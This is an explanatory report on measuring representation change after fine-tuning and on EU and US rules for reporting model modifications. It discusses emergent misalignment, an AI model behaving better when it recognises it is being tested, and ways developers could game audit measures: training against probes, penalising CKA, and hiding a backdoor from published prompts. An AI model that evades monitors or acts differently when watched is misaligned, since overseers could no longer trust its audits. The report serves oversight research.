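Many studies find the largest change in the layers near the output. Merchant and colleagues report this for BERT on two of three tasks, *MENTIS* for OLMo 2, and Ciaperoni and colleagues for a small Qwen model. A common explanation is that later layers get larger gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. If that were the full explanation, the pattern would be weak evidence of where a model represents what it has learned.

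*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested this with 240 training runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each run, Billa calculated the normalised Procrustes distance at seven depths and fitted a straight line to the seven values. A slope of 0.27 means the fitted distance is 0.27 greater at the output than at the bottom of the model, on a scale with a maximum of 1.41.

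The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary runs. Billa used nine models with four or five objectives each, and ran each of the 38 combinations under five training conditions. Two of these conditions made a positive slope likely. One froze the bottom half of the model, which all but guarantees it, and the other gave lower layers smaller learning rates. But the slope was also positive in 113 of the 114 runs under the other three conditions, so the pattern is clearly common. The final layer's share of the total change varied greatly, at 42 per cent in BERT and 99 per cent in GPT-2.

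Billa then rescaled every update so that each layer's weights changed by the same proportion, 0.1 per cent per step. If unequal updates caused the whole pattern, the slope should have disappeared. The table shows the slope before and after rescaling for two of the objectives. The first continues the model's original pretraining task. The second, SimCSE, trains a model to give a sentence nearly the same vector each time and different sentences different vectors:

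| Model | Block design | Original task | SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | sequential | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 |
| OPT 125M | sequential | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.33 → −0.23 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.85 → −0.01 |
| Pythia 160M | parallel | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.42 → −0.11 |
| CodeGen 350M | parallel | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 |

In a sequential block, the feed-forward step uses the attention step's result, while in a parallel block both steps start from the same vector. Across all four objectives, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks and in 3 of 8 with parallel blocks, though one of those 3 was barely above zero. Unequal updates therefore explain the late-layer pattern for only some models and objectives.

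A slope that remains after rescaling doesn't necessarily show that the later layers learned more. The residual stream accumulates every layer's additions, so equal changes to all layers could still add up to a larger change at the end. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of gradient size. Billa's optimiser, AdamW, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a layer with gradients ten times larger doesn't get updates ten times larger. Rescaling removes differences in update size whatever their cause, including the smaller learning rates that lower layers had in the ordinary runs used for this comparison.

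Billa did not test DPO or RLVR, but the results matter for claims about both. Das and colleagues argue that DPO acts mainly on the last ten layers, which received 56 to 64 per cent of the total squared gradient in their five models. Ten layers would be only a third of a 30-layer model. Li and colleagues note that DPO's formula resembles contrastive objectives such as SimCSE. When Billa equalised the size of the updates, the late-layer pattern disappeared in six of eight contrastive tests on text-generating models. Update size could therefore partly explain DPO's concentration in the last layers, and the same rescaling could test this.

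Das and colleagues randomised the top ten layers of Phi-2, which cut their overall score from 0.779 to 0.312. This is causal evidence, but it doesn't show where training acted, because the score is computed from those ten layers and would fall wherever training had acted. The scores are also hard to interpret, since the published formula and components give about 0.44 for the intact model rather than the reported 0.779.

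The layer that changes most isn't always the one that matters most for behaviour. In Laubrock's patching experiments, the change on negated statements was already present by the middle layers. Maruyama and Pace found a marked change in harmfulness directions at layer 15, also near the middle. Measured change in the whole representation can peak at the output even when a particular concept changes much earlier.

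### From small models to large ones

These studies used open models, because researchers need a model's weights to record its activations. In the post-training studies, the largest model with a stated size was Gemma 2 9B. Only the developers of closed frontier models, or outsiders they give internal access to, can make the same measurements on those models.

Only some results from small models hold in larger ones. When Billa trained OPT models on their original task, the slope stayed between 0.18 and 0.22 from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. But the contrast between sequential and parallel blocks had already weakened at 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, where both kept a positive slope on that task after rescaling. Because this contrast changed with a tenfold increase in size, it is a poor guide to a model hundreds of times larger. A frontier developer would learn more by comparing an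 update with placebo runs and earlier updates of the same model than by comparing it with any of these published figures.

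## What developers must now report when they modify a model

The EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, both require developers to document some modifications, but neither requires them to measure or publish changes in a model's internal representations. The duty to document depends on whether the developer planned the change, what the system is for, how much computing power (compute) the modification used, or whether the risks have changed.

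### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for models, such as language models, and for the systems that companies build with them, such as recruitment tools. Systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and medical devices usually count as high-risk. Before an organisation puts a high-risk system on the market under its own name, which makes it the system's provider, it must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

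Some later changes require a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example, and treats the modified system as a new one. It exempts changes that result from a system continuing to learn after release, if the provider determined and assessed them in advance.

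If the first assessment already covers yearly retraining, the retrained model's activations could therefore differ greatly from the old ones without triggering a new assessment, while a small unplanned change could trigger one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because the more changes they include in the first assessment, the fewer they have to reassess later.

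CERRE illustrates the difficulty with a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to judge staff for promotion, and adds personnel data and video analysis, the change is probably substantial. Other cases are less clear:

- The retailer retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
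- The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, without any new training.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

The second case would leave every activation in the model unchanged, and the third could replace the whole representation. Either might or might not count as a substantial modification. The Commission has promised guidelines on this, but had not issued them when CERRE published its paper in June 2026.

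A change can also affect systems that nobody has modified. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery, and two other systems take that score as an input. The vendor retrains the first system on data from more recent patients, as its approved plan allows, and the system becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the scores now mean something slightly different from the ones used in the other two systems' validation tests, so those systems may perform worse, even though none of the three has undergone a substantial modification.

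A provider that makes a substantial modification has to repeat the conformity assessment and update the technical documentation, which covers the system's design, data, testing and relevant changes over its lifetime. If another company makes the modification, that company becomes the provider, and the original provider has to give it the information it needs. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's 2026 law amending the AI Act, added fines for failing to supply this information.

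Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the exemption applies to a type and model of system, so a company can keep selling new copies of an old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

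### Who becomes the provider of a fine-tuned model

Different rules cover general-purpose models, which include most large language models. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. When a company fine-tunes another company's model, the main question is whether it takes on a provider's duties.

The European Commission (2025) says in its July guidelines that a developer who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the large-scale risk that the most capable models pose. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The guidelines' "indicative criterion" for a significant change is that the modification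 takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, $N$, multiplied by the number of training examples, $D$. Fine-tuning usually leaves $N$ unchanged, so it cancels out:

$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}}\approx\frac{N\,D_{\text{modification}}}{N\,D_{\text{original}}}=\frac{D_{\text{modification}}}{D_{\text{original}}}>\frac13 .$$

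To cross the threshold, a company modifying a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on more than 5 trillion additional tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls it primarily forward-looking.

Companies often can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took. They then use a third of the figure at which the Act or the guidelines presume that a model belongs to its category, which is $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models. This fallback can be much stricter, as two invented models show:

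| Original model | Training compute | One third of it | Fallback if unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, no systemic risk | $7.2\times10^{23}$ | $2.4\times10^{23}$ | $3.3\times10^{22}$ |
| Frontier model with systemic risk | $3\times10^{26}$ | $1\times10^{26}$ | $3.3\times10^{24}$ |

For the frontier model, the threshold for a company that doesn't know the original compute is a thirtieth of the threshold for a company that does. If a developer keeps its training compute secret, companies that modify its model can therefore become providers with less compute.

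According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does become a provider has to document only the changes it made and the new training data it used. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must assess and reduce the risks of the modified version and notify the Commission. The only number the notification must contain is the training compute, given to two significant figures, with an explanation of how the company estimated it.

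Free and open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation requirement unless they have systemic risk. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and not charge for the model. Even a very large modification of a small open model might therefore need no technical documentation, though the copyright and data-summary duties would still apply.

The one-third threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, all later training by that developer, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle. By this reading, an update like the one that made GPT-4o overly sycophantic in April 2025 would not create a new model, however much it changed the answers. The developer must still keep the model's documentation up to date.

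Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights, so it can be unclear whether the developer or the customer is the modifier. The guidelines say that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding this.

### Effort and effect

A compute threshold measures how much training took place, but the same amount of training can have very different effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

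Even at 1,000 tokens each, 6,000 examples total only 6 million tokens. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be more than 800,000 times that. Betley and colleagues also trained a control copy of the model on as many examples of secure code, and it gave no misaligned answers to the selected questions. The two fine-tunes took similar amounts of compute, so no compute threshold could have distinguished between them.

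Conversely, a company could exceed the threshold by training for a long time on text much like the original data, yet change the model's behaviour very little.

Compute is a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training begins and it doesn't depend on a choice of prompts or layers. The Commission could also consider other factors, because the guidelines' underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, and the one-third figure is only indicative. But the FAQ says that companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third, and that most fine-tuning won't make them providers. A company that had produced a broadly misaligned model with a few thousand examples would reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

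### Updates under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is more relevant to the original developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the Code offers a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Developers that don't sign must show compliance by other means and, according to the guidelines, may get more requests for information, including about modifications throughout a model's lifecycle.

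Under the Code's transparency chapter, developers fill in a standard form about each model that covers topics such as its architecture, training process and data. They update the form when the information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and keep earlier versions of the form for ten years.

The Code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk and requires a Model Report, which gives the developer's risk assessment and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has grounds to believe that those reasons have been seriously undermined. One example the Code gives is further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish updating the report before releasing the modified model.

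This trigger depends on a modification's effect, so it could cover a small fine-tune that falls below the compute threshold. But the developer has to notice the effect first. The Code doesn't require a comparison of activations, so a developer can base the update on behavioural tests alone.

Ciaperoni and colleagues, who propose a "transition report" for each significant change, interpret the existing rules more broadly. They argue that EU, US and Chinese rules converge on a duty to give auditable evidence of what changed and to document the causal chain behind any serious incident. The EU rules partly support this, since providers must document modifications and the Code calls for the chain of events that led to a serious incident. But a developer could describe that chain as an update, a missed test and a harmful answer, without tracing any of it to the model's activations.

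### The United States

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including the developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

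SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified" but requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. A developer could make representation change one of its criteria, or it could choose compute, test scores or its own judgement. The report describes the model as released, so a developer can comply without comparing the model with its previous version.

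New York revised its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to bring it close to California's law. The act doesn't add a measure of representation change. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028, but an auditor would have no validated measure of representation change or cutoff to apply. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to report a modification.

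### What developers publish voluntarily

Some developers have compared internal features between checkpoints without being legally required to. The clearest example in a release document is the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the testing and safety report that Anthropic published with the model.

Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Its researchers used sparse autoencoder features to compare an early post-training checkpoint with the final model on prompts designed to bring out misaligned behaviour. The features whose activation increased most included some for fake or suspicious content. When the researchers used steering to suppress representations related to recognising a test, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases.

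The comparison covers selected features on selected prompts, and the card gives no overall figure for how much post-training changed the model's representations. Outsiders can't reproduce the comparison because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights, the earlier checkpoint or the dictionary of features.

OpenAI published a similar comparison as research, separately from any model release. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. One feature, which the paper calls a "toxic persona", became more active in the misaligned models. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced the misalignment. GPT-4o's weights are also private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on it, but they can test the same idea on open models.

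Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries make it easier for anyone with enough computing power to compare an open Gemma model with a fine-tuned copy. Outsiders can't use them to study Gemini, Google's commercial model, because its weights are private.

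## Whether a measure of representation change could serve as a disclosure

A developer could already publish a CKA score with every model update, but the score would be worth disclosing only if it met four requirements. It must mean the same thing whichever developer publishes it. Someone other than the developer must be able to check it. The developer must not be able to improve the score while leaving a problem in place. Finally, at least some scores must change what a developer, customer or regulator does.

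No current measure meets all four:

| Measure | Same meaning across developers | Checkable | Hard to manipulate | Could change a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA and Procrustes distance | No | With both checkpoints, the prompts and the code | No | Rarely, because the score doesn't separate helpful from harmful change |
| Separation ratio | No, and its link with behaviour changes sign between concepts | With both checkpoints and the example pairs | Unknown | By suggesting which behaviour to test |
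| Bias shift ($\Delta B$) | Partly, with weak results for Gemma | With both checkpoints and the anchor sentences | No | By suggesting a test for bias |
| Crosscoder features | No, because they depend on the dictionary | Only by training another crosscoder | Unknown | By suggesting behaviours nobody thought to test |
| Activation patching | Yes, for one stated behaviour | With both checkpoints and the behavioural test | Unknown | By supporting a repair |

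Activation patching results are the easiest to interpret because they are rates of behaviour, such as the share of answers that recommend urgent care. But someone has to find a change in behaviour before they can use patching to study it.

### The transition report

The fullest proposal, by Ciaperoni and colleagues, is for a document instead of a single score. They set out ten requirements for explaining a change between two checkpoints, in four groups, and assess which ones an outsider could meet without the weights:

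| Group | Requirement | What the developer or auditor must do | Without the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Aligned measurement | Test both models under the same conditions | Possible |
| | Localisation | Find the layers or components that changed | Only kinds of input or topic |
| | Contrastive relevance | Link the difference to the change in behaviour | Possible, in less detail |
| Validity | Robustness | Repeat with paraphrases and other seeds | Possible |
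| | Specificity | Rule out routine drift with a placebo | Needs access to a placebo model |
| Actionability | Causal verifiability | Intervene and see whether the behaviour changes | Only by changing the prompt or context |
| | Operability | Find a way to correct the behaviour with little other damage | Only outside controls, such as system prompts |
| Monitoring | Onset localisation | Find when in training the change began | Needs intermediate checkpoints |
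| | Traceability | Link each claim to its data, prompts and settings | Partly |
| | Clarity | Write intelligibly and say how strong the evidence is | Possible |

"Possible" here means possible using only the models' answers. A report based on those answers alone could be sound, but it would not include a measurement of representation change.

Ciaperoni and colleagues include a complete sample report on their medical-advice experiment. The report labels claims as correlational or causal, links to the code, and lists the point in training when the change began as an open question. They suggest that a release committee could use such a report to hold back an update, an incident team could use it to explain a complaint, and an outside auditor could use it to review a substantial modification. They call it a candidate reporting standard and say it isn't, for now, a compliance certificate.

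The sample report uses CKA to choose a layer but gives no CKA value. It relies instead on behavioural results, such as the fall in urgent-care recommendations and the partial recovery after patching. So even the most developed proposal measures representation change as a step in the investigation but does not disclose the amount.

One objection to the proposal is that behavioural tests are enough. Ciaperoni and colleagues reply that these tests can find what changed and when, but can't anticipate later changes or guide a targeted repair, so a model could pass an audit and then fail after a minor update. Their patching and steering results give some support to the claim about repair, but their experiment doesn't support the claim about anticipation, because it started from a known change in behaviour. Their framework also starts from a known change, since it requires an explanation only after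 a behavioural score has moved past a set threshold.

They also answer the objection that an auditor could study the updated model alone. Without the reference model, an auditor can't tell which features are new and which have disappeared. Of the 20 sparse autoencoder features that changed most in their experiment, eight had become less active, and none of those eight was among the 20 most active features in the tuned model. An auditor who looked only at the tuned model's most active features would have missed them.

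Other researchers want internal measurements to become routine but do not specify a document in which to report them. Sinha and colleagues call for standardised auditing of internal features, and Elcock and colleagues want developers to monitor representations as a normal part of post-training. Jeliński and colleagues describe their own measure more cautiously, as a proxy that complements tests of a model's answers.

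### No shared scale

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) criticises CKA because its values have no intuitive meaning. A reader who learns that an update scored 0.97 can't tell whether that is a lot of change. It argues for model stitching instead, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and test how well the combined network performs a task. The result is easier to interpret because it is based on task performance, but it covers only that task.

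The problem gets worse when developers use different architectures. Sinha and colleagues found that the same training method changed internal features differently in three model families, and concluded that anyone making a claim about a method's internal effect has to name the architecture and the layer. A regulator therefore couldn't set one CKA limit for all developers.

Placebo runs offer the best way to interpret a disclosed score. Suppose two developers each report a CKA distance (1 minus CKA) of 0.030. The first developer's placebo runs range from 0.026 to 0.034, and the second's from 0.004 to 0.006. By this measure, the first update is indistinguishable from routine drift, while the second changed the model at least five times as much as any of its placebo runs did. Publishing the placebo range next to each score lets readers see this difference.

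The placebo comparison doesn't make the two developers' scores equivalent, since a change five times the placebo range could be harmless in one model and harmful in another. The developer could also exploit the choice of placebo data, because text very different from the reference model's training data may cause a lot of drift and make the real update look ordinary. An auditor should therefore choose or approve the placebo data. Nineteen placebos take little compute for a small fine-tune, but for a large model they would multiply the compute needed for post-training by 20.

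### Choosing a convenient result

A developer who chooses the prompts can largely determine the result. Suppose a fine-tune shifts activations by 2.0 on legal questions and by 0.1 on everything else. The developer could accurately report an average shift of 2.0 on a set of legal questions, or of about 0.2 on a general set in which 5 per cent of the questions are legal.

The number of prompts, the version of CKA and the layer also affect the result. With only 50 prompts, the small-sample bias that Murphy and colleagues measured could make a large change look small.

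Using the previous release as the reference model can hide gradual change. If ten updates each move the activations by 1 in the same direction, each comparison gives 1, even though the activations end up 10 away from the original model's.

A fixed protocol would remove most of this freedom by specifying the prompts, template, token position, centring, version of each measure and reference models, and by requiring results for every layer. But a protocol can also lock in a poor choice. One that required only the last token of the user's instruction, for example, could miss a change in refusal that appears a few tokens later. A standards body would have to revise the protocol as methods improve, and after each revision new scores could not be compared with earlier ones unless developers reported scores under both versions for a time.

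### Training against the measure

A public protocol also gives developers a target. The simplest way to reach it is to penalise the measure during training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) studies such a penalty, with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\lVert x_\theta-x_{\theta_0}\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $x_\theta$ and $x_{\theta_0}$ are the activations of the new and original models, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method is meant as a defence against emergent misalignment, so a developer could adopt it in good faith. But it directly reduces the distance that a disclosure might report, and a low score would then partly reflect the penalty.

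The penalty acts only on the inputs used to compute it. Suppose that training changes one weight matrix by $\Delta W$. The matrix's outputs on the published prompts stay exactly the same if

$$\Delta W\,x_i=0\quad\text{for every published input vector }x_i .$$

If the prompts supply 1,000 vectors with 4,096 entries each, $\Delta W$ can act along at least 3,096 independent directions without affecting the measurement. Measuring more tokens closes this gap, but a developer only needs to keep the change small on the published prompts. A backdoor that responds to a rare trigger could leave the representations of those prompts almost unchanged.

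Detectors have a similar weakness. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a probe fitted before fine-tuning stopped flagging harmful answers, although a newly fitted probe would still have separated them from harmless ones. For example, suppose the harmful and harmless means lie at 3 and −1 along the probe's direction, and the probe flags anything above 1. If training moves the means to 0 and −4, the old probe misses most harmful answers. The means are still 4 apart, so the separation ratio is 1, as if nothing had changed. A disclosure should therefore include the ratio and the error rates of both the old probe and a new one.

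Davari and colleagues developed a procedure that can game CKA, either raising or lowering the score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, notes that researchers have also produced CKA scores they chose in advance. Jeliński and colleagues recount an older warning from bias research. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that "debiasing" word vectors could remove bias as the standard measure defined it, while leaving the bias recoverable by other means.

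The best defence is for an auditor to keep some of the prompts secret, because a developer can't train against prompts it hasn't seen. A large gap between results on the public and secret prompts would also be a reason to investigate. If a change affects 1 in 100 prompts of some kind, 299 secret prompts of that kind have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected prompt. One prompt would hardly move the average, so the auditor should also look at the largest individual shifts. Secret prompts have to be replaced once the developer could have recorded them, which costs money and makes results from different years harder to compare. A fixed public set can provide that comparison over time.

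Developers could also inflate a measure. If they applied a harmless rotation to the model's representations before every release, a coordinate-dependent measure would be large each time, and a harmful change wouldn't stand out. An auditor can avoid this by using a measure that ignores rotation, or by fitting a rotation on neutral text to align the two models before subtracting their activations.

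### Who can check the figure

An outsider can't recalculate the score without both checkpoints. Publishing both would solve this, but it can't be undone, and many companies won't do it for commercial reasons. The main alternative is to let auditors run the measurement inside the company, either during visits or while working there for a longer period.

The measurement itself would take little computing power. Running a 400-billion-parameter model on 2,000 prompts of 200 tokens takes about $3.2\times10^{17}$ operations, or 13 GPU-minutes at the speed assumed earlier for training. By comparison, one placebo run of the large post-training described earlier would take about 17,000 GPU-hours. Storage is manageable, at about 800 gigabytes per checkpoint with 2 bytes per parameter.

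The larger difficulties are staffing, security and independence. Giving more people access to the weights increases the risk of a leak. An evaluator who depends on the developer for computers, accounts and explanations may find it hard to challenge a result. Fixed access rights and a contract that the developer can't end because of an unwelcome finding would help.

The auditor also has to know that it has the right files. The developer can file a hash of each checkpoint with the auditor when it is trained. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and altering even one weight would change it. The auditor could then compare the checkpoint's answers with those of the public service to check that customers get the same model. Small numerical differences between computers would make some answers differ, so the auditor would look for clear mismatches rather than expect identical text.

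### Three possible uses

Publishing the number is the least suitable use of the measure. Readers would probably rank models by it, even though models don't share a scale, and developers would have an incentive to keep it low. That could discourage useful changes, because repairing a safety problem also changes a model's representations. Elcock and colleagues found that the distance from the reference model kept growing even while some behaviours recovered, so the number could rise as a model improves.

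**A trigger for more testing.** A measure used to trigger more testing can be less accurate than a published number, since a false alarm only leads to another test. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 updates are harmful, and that the trigger flags 90 per cent of the harmful updates and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 45 harmful updates and 95 harmless ones, so about a third of the alarms would be correct. If screening takes 3 minutes per model and full testing takes 156 minutes, the time for the slowest test in Jeliński and colleagues' comparison, screening all 1,000 and testing only the flagged ones would take about 414 hours instead of 2,600. But five harmful updates would get no further testing. For a developer with a few major releases a year, the time saved wouldn't justify that risk, so the trigger should only add tests to a fixed minimum.

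Candidates for such a trigger exist, but their cutoffs may not work in other settings. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) follows checkpoints along seven directions related to alignment. One axis explains 78.6 per cent of the variance in the checkpoints' drift, which would make monitoring simple, but the paper says that deployment may require recalibration. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes a score based on weights instead of activations, which measures how far a fine-tune would move the weights in directions to which the model's safety training is especially sensitive. Calculating it requires only the training data and a matrix prepared in advance, so a developer could use it before release. The score distinguished dangerous from safe datasets when training updated all the weights, but it was less reliable for LoRA, which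 many companies use.

Raju proposes Shesha for the same purpose. But it performed about as well as CKA and Procrustes once the thresholds were comparable, so the choice of threshold matters more than the choice among these measures.

A trigger should also run during training. When Elcock and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with SFT, its instruction-following score had already fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint they tested and 11.8 points by the end, so a check made only before release would have come after most of the decline.

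A measure of representation change has the fewest problems when it is used as confidential evidence for an auditor. The auditor can see both checkpoints, choose new prompts, ask for placebos and request a patching experiment if a result looks odd. The score doesn't need a scale shared across models, because the auditor compares the model with its own earlier versions and placebos. The public has to trust the auditor, but publishing the protocol, the auditor's name and a summary of the conclusions would reduce this problem without revealing the secret prompts.

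### A sample record

The following record describes an invented update. A developer has fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter assistant for a bank's customer service, and an auditor has repeated the measurements inside the company.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference model | Assistant 3.0, the previous release; hash filed with the auditor |
| Tuned model | Assistant 3.1; hash filed with the auditor |
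| Training | SFT with LoRA on 20,000 banking conversations, 10 million tokens |
| Public inputs | 1,000 general prompts, plus 200 contrastive pairs each for refusal and sycophancy |
| Auditor's inputs | The same numbers of each, written by the auditor and not shown to the developer before training |
| Measurement | Layer 24 of 32, fixed before training; last template token before the answer for prompts and refusal pairs, last answer token for sycophancy; same template for both models; debiased CKA; other layers in an annex |
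| Placebos | 19 runs on retail conversations approved by the auditor, with the same settings and number of tokens |
| Behavioural test | 200 harmful requests from each set of inputs |
| Limits | One real training run; two named concepts; no patching experiment; English text only |

The results are as follows, with the placebo range in brackets:

| Result | Public inputs | Auditor's inputs |
|---|---|---|
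| CKA as an angle | 6.1° (4.8° to 6.9°) | 6.4° (4.9° to 7.2°) |
| Normalised Procrustes distance | 0.21 (0.17 to 0.24) | 0.22 (0.17 to 0.25) |
| Separation ratio for refusal | 0.93 (0.90 to 1.04) | 0.71 (0.89 to 1.05) |
| Separation ratio for sycophancy | 1.02 (0.95 to 1.06) | 1.01 (0.94 to 1.07) |
| Harmful requests refused by the reference model | 188 of 200 | 186 of 200 |
| Harmful requests refused by the tuned model | 184 of 200 (178 to 191) | 158 of 200 (176 to 190) |

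A regulator could conclude that the update made the assistant refuse fewer of the auditor's harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 93 to 79 per cent, while the lowest rate for any placebo was 88 per cent. That is enough to ask the developer to fix the problem before release, and to ask why the public prompts didn't reveal it. The developer may have trained on those prompts or similar ones, or the auditor may have covered topics that the public set leaves out. The training data would help to settle this.

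If the developer had published only the two whole-representation measures, the update would have looked routine, because both are within the placebo range on both sets of inputs.

The separation ratio for refusal is far below the placebo range on the auditor's inputs, which is consistent with the fall in refusals. But the record doesn't show that the lost separation caused the fall, because nobody tested this by patching the activations. The regulator also couldn't compare the ratio of 0.71 with another developer's, or conclude that concepts missing from the record stayed the same.

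The regulator would have reached the same decision from the refusal test without the internal measurements. The ratio would have been useful only if the auditor had calculated it first and used it to decide what to test. Suppose the auditor had screened 50 concepts this way. With 19 placebos, each concept has a 10 per cent chance of falling outside the placebo range even if the update is no different from a placebo, so about five would do so by chance. Running five unnecessary behavioural tests would be worthwhile if the screening also led the auditor to find a loss of refusals that it hadn't planned to look for.
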